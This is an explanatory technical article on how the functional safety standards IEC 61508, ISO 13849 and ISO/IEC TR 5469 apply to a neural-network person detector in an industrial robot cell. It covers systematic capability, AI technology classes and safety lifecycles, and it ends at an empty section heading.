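# Systematic capability under IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 for machine-learning pipelines

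## Systematic capability, performance levels and the machine-learning pipeline

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and committees in individual industries base their own standards on it. ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), serves a similar purpose for the control systems of machines such as presses, packaging lines and industrial robots. Both are standards for functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with risks that a control system must reduce by working correctly.

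Both standards were developed for hardware and hand-written software. To guard against software mistakes, they prescribe how developers specify, design, review and test a program. Manufacturers now want neural networks to do some of the same jobs, such as spotting a person near a robot in a camera image. Such a network gets its behaviour from training on example images, so engineers disagree about whether developers can meet these requirements for it at all.

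### Safety functions and how they fail

A safety function is an action that keeps a machine safe against a stated hazard. "Stop the robot when a person enters its cell" qualifies, but "make the robot safe" names neither the hazard nor the action. Under IEC 61508, safety functions rank below designs that remove the hazard and above warnings to the user. Stopping the robot takes a sensor that detects the person, a logic unit that decides whether to stop, and a switching device that cuts power to the robot's drives, and the function fails if any of these parts fails.

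Some failures come from hardware that wears out or breaks, such as a relay contact that welds shut or a camera's image sensor that dies. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with records on thousands of relays can predict the failure rate. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, a talk to an industry group called the 61508 Association, bases the whole treatment of random hardware failures on this point, because engineers can calculate with predictable rates.

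The IEC defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Suppose a controller counts milliseconds in a 32-bit variable, and the program misbehaves when the variable overflows. Every such controller will fail after 49.7 days of running. Replacing it with a new unit of the same type does not help, and neither does adding an identical unit as a backup, since both will fail at the same time if they were switched on together.

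### Failure-rate bands: SIL and PL

Both standards express how dependable a safety function must be as a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a fault that merely stops the robot unnecessarily does not count.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849 defines five performance levels, PL a to PL e. The band given below for each level includes its lower limit and excludes its upper limit.

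| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | no equivalent |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | no equivalent | SIL 4 |

PL d and SIL 2 therefore cover the same range of dangerous failure rates. A machine running around the clock at that level would average 114 to 1,140 years between dangerous failures. A thousand such machines would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year in total. Not all of these would injure someone, since an injury also requires a person to be exposed to the hazard before anyone notices the fault.

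The hourly bands apply to functions that work continuously or that face a demand more than once a year. For rarer demands, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, IEC 61508 has a parallel set of bands for the probability of failure per demand. People walk into robot cells many times a week, so the hourly bands apply here.

Besides the failure-rate calculation, a PL also depends on ISO 13849's requirements for the control system's architecture, the share of hardware failures the system detects itself, common-cause failures, and systematic failures. PL d and SIL 2 match in failure rate, but that alone does not show that software written to one standard satisfies the other.

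### Why a failure rate is not enough for software

When safety functions were all hardware, engineers worried mostly about random failure. With software, their main concern became systematic failure, because software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program does the same thing on its first day and its ten-thousandth, so any fault it contains was there at delivery.

How often a systematic fault is triggered depends on the factory as much as on the program. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists triggers including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incorrect or incomplete input from sensors. A fault triggered by low sunlight through a west-facing door may never appear at one site but appear every clear evening at another, so a failure rate from the first site is a poor guide to the second.

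In Part 3 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which covers software, IEC states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may nevertheless claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. A SIL 2 function that includes software therefore still has an hourly failure-rate figure. Engineers calculate the hardware's share of that figure, while for the software they show that they followed the prescribed work.

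The IEC's requirements for systematic capability are a convention based on industry's experience and judgement, which come from decades of work with conventional hardware and hand-written programs. Even a developer who found some way to meet every requirement for a neural network would be relying on a link between good process and few failures that industry observed in a different kind of software.

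### Systematic capability

Because IEC 61508 relies on a way of working, it needs a scale for how thorough the work has been. The 2010 edition introduced one called systematic capability (SC), which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. Clause 3.5.9 of Part 4, whose wording Reeve reproduces, defines SC as a measure of the confidence that an element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of a specified SIL, for a specified element safety function, provided that the user applies the element according to its safety manual.

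An element is a hardware or software part of a safety system for which someone can claim systematic capability. Its systematic safety integrity is, roughly, its freedom from dangerous systematic failures. The safety manual sets out the conditions under which the claim holds, and IEC 61508 requires one.

Reeve's example is a temperature sensor with SC 2. Its element safety function is to measure from 0 to 100 °C, with a tolerance of 2 °C, and to report the result as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. SC 2 means that this function meets the systematic requirements of SIL 2 when the user installs, operates and maintains the sensor as the manual prescribes. The rating does not cover measurements at 130 °C or any other signal the sensor might put out. "An SC 2 sensor" leaves out the function and the conditions of use, so arguments about the rating should address the full claim.

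SC is also separate from the hardware figures. On a specimen data sheet for a position sensor, Reeve lists undetected dangerous hardware failures at 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a rating of PL c and, on a separate line, SC 2. The sensor's development work would support SIL 2, but its hardware failure rate limits it to SIL 1 when demands are frequent. The weaker of the two ratings sets the limit, so an SC 2 element used on its own cannot meet SIL 3, however good its hardware figures are.

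Developers can establish systematic capability in three ways, which the standard labels Routes 1S, 2S and 3S.

- Route 1S is compliant development: the developer follows the standard's lifecycle from specification to validation and applies the techniques it prescribes for the level.
- Route 2S is proven in use: the developer shows from records of earlier operation, in sufficiently similar conditions and in an amount that grows with the claim, that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely.
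- Route 3S is assessment of existing software: for a program that someone wrote without following the standard, the developer assembles evidence after the fact and compares it with a dedicated set of requirements in Part 3.

Route 1S, the ordinary route, centres on tables that grade techniques by level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, without recommendation, or not recommended. In the table for validating a complete system, functional testing is highly recommended at all four levels. Statistical testing has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and is recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Documentation is mandatory at every level, but diagrams and plain descriptions are adequate at the low end, while the high end requires content checklists, a consistent layout across the organisation and formal change control. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to document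 the reason and justify it.

Moving from SC 2 to SC 3 is thus an increase in rigour, not a measured tenfold reduction in remaining faults. Reeve notes that assessing SC takes some qualitative judgement and that the assessor should be independent of the people who did the work.

The clause number 3.5.9 is from the 2010 edition, which is still the published one. Voting on IEC's 2026 text of Part 3 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the SC that an element has achieved, which people often confuse. Judging by IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, the clause numbers will also change.

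### The V-model

Route 1S for software follows the V-model. The left side of the V runs down through specification and design to the code, and the right side runs back up through the tests. Each test's expected result comes from the step at the same level on the left.

One example is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening with a small program that switches a machine off when something breaks a beam.

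At the top left of the V, the developers write the software safety requirements specification, which states what the safety software must do. For the curtain, it might require the output to go off within 20 milliseconds once any beam has been dark for two scans in a row. The architecture, one level down, divides the software into modules, with one reading the light receivers, another counting dark scans for each beam, and a third driving the output. The detailed design then specifies each module's inputs, outputs and limits. At the bottom, a programmer writes the code, including a line that compares the count with two.

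The tests then go up the right side. In module testing, testers feed the counter one dark scan, which must leave the output on, and then two, which must switch it off. In integration testing, they join the modules to each other and then to the actual electronics. Validation is at the top right, where testers push a rod through the beams of the finished device and check the output's timing against the original specification.

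Verification and traceability run alongside the development steps. Verification means checking the output of each step against its input, so a reviewer compares the architecture with the specification, and the module design with the architecture. Traceability means keeping documented links from each hazard to a requirement, a design element, code and a test, and back again. If a reviewer asks why a line of code compares the count with two, the developer can show the numbered requirement behind it and the test that checks that requirement.

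If the programmer typed 3 instead of 2, the module test would catch the error. The programmer would then change one character, and an analysis of the change would show which tests to rerun.

### From images to weights to a running program

Detectors that recognise people in camera images are usually built by supervised learning. Engineers supply examples labelled with the correct answers, and a training program fits a network to them, so nobody writes a rule for recognising a person.

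The work begins with data collection, in which engineers record images with and without people in them, using cameras like the one they mean to use. A person then labels each image $x_i$ with the correct answer $y_i$, for example 1 if anyone is in the cell and 0 otherwise. Many detectors learn from boxes drawn around each person instead, but the principle is the same. The engineers then divide the images into a set for training, a set for comparing candidate models, and a set kept back for a final test.

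A neural network is a long formula. It takes the pixel values of an image, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The multipliers are the weights, and even a small detector has millions. Write $f(x;w)$ for the score that the network gives image $x$ with weights $w$. Training looks for weights that make the average error over the $N$ training images small:

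$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct answer. The training program takes a small batch of images, works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because the starting weights and usually the order of the images are random, two runs on the same data generally end with different weights.

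The next step is model selection, in which engineers train several versions, compare them on the images set aside for the purpose, and keep one. They also choose a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a person. Machine-learning engineers call the comparison images the validation set, but this is unrelated to validation under IEC 61508, where testers check the finished system against its safety requirements.

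Developers then convert the chosen network for the device that will run it, often rounding the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Rounding shifts the scores slightly, so an image that scored 0.51 before conversion may score 0.49 afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would then miss the person in the image.

On the device, the inference software scales each camera frame, runs the network's multiplications, compares the score with the threshold and sets an output. Programmers write this software line by line, and the V-model suits it as well as it suits a light curtain. ISO and IEC make a similar distinction in TR 5469, their technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers can review the C++ libraries underlying a network under IEC 61508-3, but ISO and IEC think existing standards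 are more likely to fall short for the deep-learning model itself.

The problem is the learned model, which consists of the network structure and its weights. For the light curtain, a programmer wrote code to implement a design. The pipeline's behaviour comes from reducing $L$, and the only information about people in $L$ is in the labelled images. A requirement to detect every person can therefore affect the weights only through decisions about which images to collect, how to label them and how heavily to penalise a miss. ISO and IEC call this kind of development "less specification-driven", and some critics doubt that anyone can write a complete specification of a person's appearance.

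The bottom of the V, where individual modules are designed and tested, is missing too. The curtain's counting module had its own purpose and test, but a single weight has neither, and usually a layer of weights doesn't either. A reviewer who asks why a particular weight has its value can learn only that training produced it.

Correcting a fault in a neural network also differs from correcting one in conventional software. Suppose the network misses people who crouch in dark overalls on a dark floor. The engineers collect more images of this kind and retrain the network. Retraining changes nearly every weight, and may also change how the network responds to people standing upright in yellow vests, whom it previously detected well. The engineers can't fix the fault by changing one character, as they sometimes can in code, and they have no obvious way to tell which earlier tests are still valid.

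A network's failure to detect crouching people fits the definition of a systematic failure much better than that of a random one, even though engineers measure such misses in percentages. Once the weights are fixed, every copy of the network gives the same image the same score every time. The cause is in the design, here a shortage of crouching figures in the training data, and only a change to the design removes it. ISO and IEC likewise treat a model as incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases. A miss rate of one in a thousand test images depends on how often crouching figures appeared in that test set, so the rate in use will be higher where people crouch more often.

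### The robot cell

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate these points. An industrial robot works in a cell with a 6 m by 5 m floor. An overhead camera covers the whole floor, and a neural network examines each image. The robot must stop whenever a person is inside the cell, including anyone who has been there since before the robot started.

The detector must send its stop signal within 0.3 s of a person entering. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers about half a metre in that time, and the robot needs further time to brake.

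The required level is PL d, which ISO 13849's risk graph assigns to a hazard that can cause serious injury, to which people are frequently exposed, and which they have some chance of avoiding. PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so dangerous failures of the function must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hardware failure rates of the camera, the computer, the safety controller and the device that cuts power to the drives all count towards this limit.

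Systematic capability does not add up in that way. The system has one camera and one network, with no independent second detector, so a systematic fault in the detector defeats the safety function by itself. The detector, meaning the camera, computer, inference software and learned model together, therefore needs SC 2. The learned model is the part that has no established method.

The full claim, modelled on Reeve's temperature sensor example, would be that the detector has SC 2 for signalling within 0.3 s that a person is inside the marked floor area, when the user installs and operates it as the safety manual prescribes, within its operating domain. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the detector must work, including lighting, clothing and posture. If the manual leaves out people kneeling beside the robot's base, the claim does not cover them, but the safety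 function must still do so.

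## Finding out which requirements apply and whether the standards admit learned software

The robot cell is a machine, so its builder would normally start with a machinery standard and turn to IEC 61508 only where that standard refers to it. According to DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1 (Juli 2023)*, a note from Germany's statutory accident insurers, builders can use either of two machinery standards, ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, to develop a machine's safety controls, including the software. For a detector trained on images, both lead to IEC 61508 fairly quickly.

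### The software clause of ISO 13849-1

Clause 7 of the 2023 edition sorts software by who supplies it. Embedded software, such as the program in a light curtain, comes inside a component from its manufacturer, and the machine's user is not supposed to change it. The machine builder adds application software for a particular machine, such as the logic that determines which guard door stops which drive.

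The clause also sorts software by programming language. A limited variability language lets the programmer connect ready-made function blocks in a diagram, such as a block that monitors an emergency stop button. A full variability language, such as C++, can express almost any program. The contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, shows a separate subclause on deciding between the two. The engineering firm NewTec reports that software in a limited variability language, with validated blocks on tested hardware, now qualifies for a shortened, two-stage V-model. Application software in a full variability language has to meet the requirements for embedded software.

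Those requirements, which largely go back to earlier editions, become stricter as the performance level rises.

| Required level | Main measures for embedded software |
|---|---|
| PL a, b | A lifecycle with verification and validation; documented specification and design; modular, structured code; functional tests; repeated checks after a change |
| PL c, d | The same, plus quality and configuration management, suitable languages and tools, small modules with fully defined interfaces, coding rules, code review with control-flow analysis, wider testing, and an impact analysis for each change |
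| PL e | The lifecycle requirements of IEC 61508-3 for SIL 3; or the PL c and d measures, if two channels run software that differs in specification, design and code |

ISO 13849's list of software requirements is short compared with the tables of IEC 61508-3. The accident insurers' research institute, IFA (2020), called the earlier edition's requirements for embedded software "very general and concise" and published a separate guide to applying them.

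The robot cell needs PL d. If a camera manufacturer sells the detector as a finished product, its software is embedded. If the machine builder trains the network in-house, the result is application software, but the embedded requirements still apply because the code around it is written in C++ or a similar language. The table's middle row applies in both cases.

The inference software can meet every requirement in that row, while the learned model can meet some of them on paper. Control-flow analysis, for example, looks for branches and loops that could send a program down an unexpected path. A typical image network performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever the picture shows, so the analysis finds nothing wrong, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises someone kneeling. The requirement for small modules with fully defined interfaces is harder to meet, because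 nobody can state what an individual group of weights is for.

The shortened V-model makes sense for programs in a limited variability language because a reviewer can read the diagram of function blocks and see what the machine will do. This reason does not carry over to a neural network, though a developer might try to classify one as such a program because the file that stores it also describes a diagram of predefined operations. The network's diagram is nearly the same for a detector of people and a detector of forklifts, and the difference is in the weights.

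ISO 13849-1 excludes specific requirements for the design of components from its scope and refers designers to other ISO and IEC standards (ISO, 2023). The IEC 61496 series covers equipment that detects people, including vision-based devices. The middle row of the table is therefore not a complete set of design rules for a detector.

One concession covers components whose embedded software has no safety evidence, such as an ordinary industrial controller. Builders may use them up to PL b, or up to PL d in two channels that rely on different technologies. The robot cell has only one channel, so as designed it cannot use the second option.

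### IEC 62061 and complex subsystems

IEC 62061 is more explicit. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current consolidated version, covers the design, integration and validation of a machine's safety controls but not the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. The scope text published by BSI, the British standards body, assigns that work to IEC 61508 or standards linked to it, and gives systems on chip and microcontroller boards as examples of what counts as complex.

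A computer that runs a neural network on camera images is well past that threshold. Under IEC 62061, the machine builder can combine a finished detector with a safety controller and the device that switches off the drives, and calculate whether the whole function reaches its target. The builder cannot use the standard to design the detector. The choice between the two machinery standards therefore determines how the builder assembles the safety function, but whether the learned model is acceptable depends on IEC 61508 either way.

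### Whether Table A.2 bans AI

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010, which grades software architecture techniques, includes the row "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. The robot cell's target corresponds to SIL 2, so engineers who read the row as a ban on AI would rule out learned software for the cell. The belief that such bans exist also appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which states that some international standards explicitly forbid AI but doesn't name them.

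The row covers much less than that. The neighbouring rows deal with ways for a running system to cope with its own faults: retrying a failed operation, continuing with reduced functions, and reconfiguring the system while it operates. Part 7 of IEC 61508, which describes the techniques, presents AI fault correction similarly, as a program that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that might come directly from the specification. This sounds like an expert system of the 1990s. In the robot cell, the row would apply to a program that detected a camera failure and worked out how to keep the robot running, but not to a network that detects people on the floor.

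The standard also allows a developer to use a technique marked "not recommended". The developer must record the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor, which is a real obstacle.

Correcting faults and detecting people are too different for the analogy between them to support a ban. The best argument for the wider reading appeals to purpose, since a committee that distrusted AI for correcting faults would presumably have distrusted it for detecting people too. That may well be true of its members, but the neighbouring row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades, which suggests that the committee was worried about systems that change their behaviour during operation. A network with fixed weights doesn't do this, although it is still difficult to explain what the weights do.

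Rail engineers have had a similar argument over EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. A 2026 draft amendment is meant to clear up misunderstandings about the standard's provisions on AI. *Railway Applications*, the notice for the amendment, says that it will add guidance and clarifications without changing the technical requirements, partly because mature standards for verifying AI in such settings do not exist yet.

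Although IEC 61508 does not ban learned models, Part 3 covers them as it does any software that forms part of a safety-related system, so all the other rows apply to them, along with the specification, design and testing clauses. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings resist analysis. He adds that statistical evaluation could in theory replace these techniques but is controversial for safety software. The 2010 edition thus lets a developer submit a neural network for assessment but offers little help in passing that assessment.

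### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to fill part of this gap. It classifies AI by how far existing standards can deal with the technology and by how much the safety function depends on it.

The first axis has three classes. For AI technology class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards to develop and review the technology. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk as far as necessary. For class III, existing standards are not enough and no adequate additional methods are known.

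The second axis is the usage level. The examples in the right-hand column are invented for the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network's score stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for dirt on the lens and alerts a technician |
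| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the code of the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | A language model drafts the code of an advisory display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the robot when people approach, so a light curtain has to stop it less often |
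| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II needs an additional set of requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set of requirements when they published the report. At level D the class does not matter, because safety depends on the separation between the AI and the safety function, which engineers can assess in the usual way. Learning during operation is acceptable only at level D.

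Ladkin stresses that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. But he adds that courts and other outside bodies treat IEC documents, whether informative or normative, as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. A manufacturer who ignored the report might have to explain why if an accident occurred.

### Classifying the robot-cell detector

The detector is at usage level A1 because the network's score leads to a stop with no person in between. Routing the signal through a conventional safety controller does not change the level, since the controller only acts on the network's output. If the engineers freeze the weights before delivery, the detector also satisfies the condition that A1 technology must not learn in operation.

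Assigning the classes takes more work, because they apply to the separate technology elements inside a component. Ordinary libraries and inference code can be class I, and usually so can the logic that translates a model and its weights into executable form. Annex A of TR 5469 covers the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one for such elements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies weights by whether engineers can understand them. Class I is possible if an engineer chose the values by hand, because they reflect knowledge that a reviewer can check. It can also be possible if a training program produced the values but engineers could analyse and verify them afterwards. For example, a pressure mat at the cell door could learn a single threshold, 18 kilograms, from recordings of people stepping on it. An engineer can compare that figure with the lightest person likely to enter and accept or change it. Nobody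 can do the same with several million weights that jointly respond to the outline of a person seen from above. TR 5469 treats neural networks as the typical case of parameters too complex to understand and verify in this way, so the learned model is not class I.

That leaves class II or class III. TR 5469 proposes a procedure for deciding, not a numerical test. The procedure has three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage the developers name the properties they want, break these down into topics, find methods that address each topic and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine the criteria into one argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

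For the robot cell, one desired property of the data might be that it covers everyone who can be on the floor, including people kneeling behind the robot's base. Posture would be one topic under that property. A method might be to plan recordings for each posture in each part of the cell, and an acceptance criterion would set how many are enough. If the developers can complete a chain like this for every important property, with methods strong enough for PL d, the model is class II. If they can't complete a chain because nobody knows a method that works, the model is class III.

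The learned model's class depends on the safety argument, so a developer who declares "class II" at the start of a project still has to produce the evidence for it. ISO and IEC note that the additional methods differ in effectiveness between applications and usage levels, so the same network might be class II in a function with a modest target and class III in a more demanding one. The class can also change over time, because class III depends on which methods are known. The robot-cell detector can reasonably be treated as class II for now, on the condition that the evidence supports it.

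Ladkin has a more basic objection to the report. As he reads it, TR 5469 treats an AI component as an oracle, a store of knowledge that conventional code consults. He shows that this does not fit adaptive flight control, such as the system NASA tested on a modified F-15. There the neural network helped produce commands for the control surfaces, and its output was part of a feedback loop. He concludes that the report's considerations do not apply to such designs without changes. His criticism seems right for flight control but matters little for the person detector, which has fixed weights and returns a score to conventional code. This is close to the arrangement that Ladkin says the report was written for.

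### The third edition's scope clause

The classes were advisory until IEC took them up in its revision of IEC 61508. The 2025 draft of Part 1 adds an item called "software technology classes" to the scope. Under this item, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. The item does not mention class III. According to a note, safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class.

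For the robot cell, that note would let the developers assess the detector's computer under IEC 61508 even if the learned model turned out to be class III, but they could not then claim that the standard supports the whole detector. Class III is out of scope rather than forbidden, though the effect may be similar for someone who needs a certificate.

The 2010 edition covers all safety software and lets developers argue for departures from its recommended techniques. Under the draft clause, the outcome would depend first on a classification that TR 5469 leaves to judgement. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the available methods are adequate for the same network, and so about whether the standard applies to it at all.

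The scope item in IEC's draft of Part 3 names all three classes, but the sentence is missing words. It could mean that Part 3 applies to all of them, or that it applies to class I and a condition for the others was left out. The drafts also disagree on where Part 4 defines the classes. Part 1 gives clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, while Part 3 gives 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 1 is probably wrong, because the contents list in the draft of Part 4 gives 3.2.17 as "direct verification", a term about checking the output of software tools. The wording of these drafts is too unreliable to support a legal or commercial argument.

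Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed at the same time as voting on Part 3, and IEC had not yet published Part 1 in December 2026. Committees can only approve or reject a text at that stage, so its technical content should be fixed. In its summary of changes, IEC says that the scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, with "software technology class" in brackets after the term. Some form of the clause has therefore survived. IEC also mentions references to external guidance, and gives clause numbers for new requirements on human factors and security but none for AI. This is consistent with a scope clause that leaves class II to another document. It doesn't confirm that the condition about TS 22440 is unchanged, so a developer should check the published text before relying on that condition.

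In the summaries, IEC also says that Part 3 will give guidance on "data driven systems" in a separate annex. That phrase alone is not evidence that the annex covers machine learning, because in the 2010 edition it refers to general-purpose programs that engineers configure with tables of data, such as a railway interlocking loaded with one station's track layout.

### The status of TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into something a developer can follow and an assessor can check. Its proposers wrote in a notice on BSI's website that the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508.

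Part 1 of the specification contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard against an AI system's mistakes, and AI as a development tool. DIN's description of Part 1 says developers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards, so TS 22440 will not replace IEC 61508 for the robot cell, and a class II detector will need both.

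The third edition of IEC 61508 may well be published before ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The project entry for Part 3 shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and Part 1 was still listed as a project in May. After a committee draft, a technical specification normally needs another ballot before publication, and there is no sign that any part had come out by December 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the condition in its 2025 draft, class II software would for a time be admissible only together with unpublished requirements.

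*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a mailing-list post by someone involved in the work, written in the week the group met in Sydney. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function at that moment, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He could also imagine a time when he would have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. Meanwhile, he wanted AI developers to adopt requirements management and configuration management, and to provide solid proof that their concept is valid.

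### What a developer can do in the meantime

A project that starts now can work to the 2010 edition, which has no class boundary in its scope. The developers would apply Part 3 in full to the conventional code, use TR 5469 as a guide for the learned model, and document each place where a recommended technique does not fit and what they did instead. They would need an assessor who accepts this approach, and should check this during planning rather than after a year of data collection. They should also ask which edition the assessor will apply if the third edition is published before the project ends.

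A speaker at ISA (2024), an event on safety and security in automation, suggested using a safety case to hold such a patchwork together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The speaker compared it to arguing in a court of law. A safety case can cover matters that the standards leave out, but it doesn't establish compliance with IEC 61508 if an assessor finds the argument weak, so a customer who asks for SC 2 may not accept it as a substitute. European machinery law, covered in a later section, adds further requirements.

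Alternatively, the builder could use a certified laser scanner to stop the robot and use the network only to slow it down when someone comes near. The network would then be at usage level C, where its failure no longer defeats the safety function, provided the builder does not rely on it to meet PL d. A class II network would still need additional requirements at that level, and TR 5469 offers no suitable set of requirements for class III. The class would not matter at level D, but that level requires enough separation that the network cannot influence the safety function, and slowing the robot when someone approaches probably counts as an influence.

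Many builders will find the scanner sensible. But if its flat beam cannot detect a person kneeling behind the robot's base, choosing it gives up what made the camera attractive. The developers are then back at A1, with a learned model that they have to get into class II.

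## Choosing a safety lifecycle for a learned component

Once developers know which requirements apply, they plan the work using a safety lifecycle. This divides a project into phases, from the first concept to scrapping the machine, and defines each phase's inputs and outputs. The IEC 61508 lifecycle for the whole system has sixteen phases. Developers build the safety system in phase 10, which contains smaller lifecycles for hardware and software. The V-model describes the software lifecycle. An assessor judging a claim of SC 2 will go through these phases and ask for the documents.

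Teams that train networks seldom work in this order. They train a model, look at the images it got wrong, collect more like them and train again. According to HiPEAC's notice for *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, a webinar by two engineers from the Spanish research centre IKERLAN, AI development "crashes head-on with traditional safety development processes". Several groups have proposed ways to reconcile the two, and the proposals differ mainly in how much of the existing lifecycle they keep.

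### Extending the lifecycle that assessors know

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a conventional functional safety lifecycle as a reasonable starting point for a learned component and suggests keeping most of it. Developers choose their lifecycle during safety planning. They may adapt the V-model to incremental development, in which case they repeat validation tests as the learned model changes.

Annex D of the report matches the phases of IEC 61508 with the processes of ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard for the lifecycle of AI systems. Many of the pairs are obvious, such as decommissioning with disposal. Machine learning appears mainly in the row for software design and development, which has three counterparts: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and implementation. In IEC 61508-3, this phase includes architecture, detailed design, coding and module tests, but Annex D doesn't break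 it down. The annex therefore shows where training belongs in the lifecycle but not what should replace module design and module tests, which a network lacks.

Annex D of TR 5469 doesn't prescribe documents. IEC 61508 defines the inputs, activities and outputs of its phases, while ISO/IEC 5338 defines processes. A project that uses the annex therefore still takes its document list from IEC 61508, including the safety requirements specification, validation plan, design documents and test reports. TR 5469 adds documentation of the learning process, the relevance of the data, and the training, validation and test sets. The annex mainly adds continuous validation to the right side of the V-model, checking the model again after release.

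The mapping is weak in places. It has no row for IEC 61508's phase 11, which covers other risk reduction measures, such as a fence. It matches hazard and risk analysis only to the general risk management process, which in ordinary projects also covers late deliveries and budget overruns. A team could therefore fill in its risk register without considering how the robot arm could hurt a person. The main text of TR 5469 avoids this problem by basing hazard analysis on IEC 61508 or a similar standard, and developers should follow the main text on this point.

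AI-FSM also builds on the existing lifecycle. FSM stands for functional safety management, the plans, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its safety work. AI-FSM comes from SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated from 2022 to 2025. *AI-FSM* (2024), the project's entry in the Zenodo research archive, describes it as an annex that developers apply together with their conventional procedures. The entry is labelled v1.0, but its file is v2.0, so a safety plan should cite v2.0.

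The lifecycle follows the V-model and adds steps for the learned component. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in the European Union's research database, lists these steps as setting up the training and validation data, training the model, and inference during operation. AI-FSM is an annex, so the usual safety plan, specifications and verification reports remain. For the robot cell, the extra steps could produce a data specification with a report on the recorded images, a training record that identifies the chosen model, and a report on tests of the model on its final computer.

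*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) had argued for the same approach in cars. ISO 26262 is the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508. A learned component has to exchange data with conventional safety software and run on safety hardware, so engineers must integrate and test them together anyway. A separate standard would take a long time to agree and might contradict the existing ones. The paper therefore assigns each machine-learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires, and a developer must either supply that document or argue that it is unnecessary.

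They also start the machine-learning work in the concept phase, whereas others had treated a network as a single software unit. This would help in the robot cell. If the developers know early that the camera has a poor view of one corner, they can fence that corner off so the network doesn't have to handle a hard case. If they first consider the network during software design, the layout may already be fixed.

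### Results and assessments of AI-FSM

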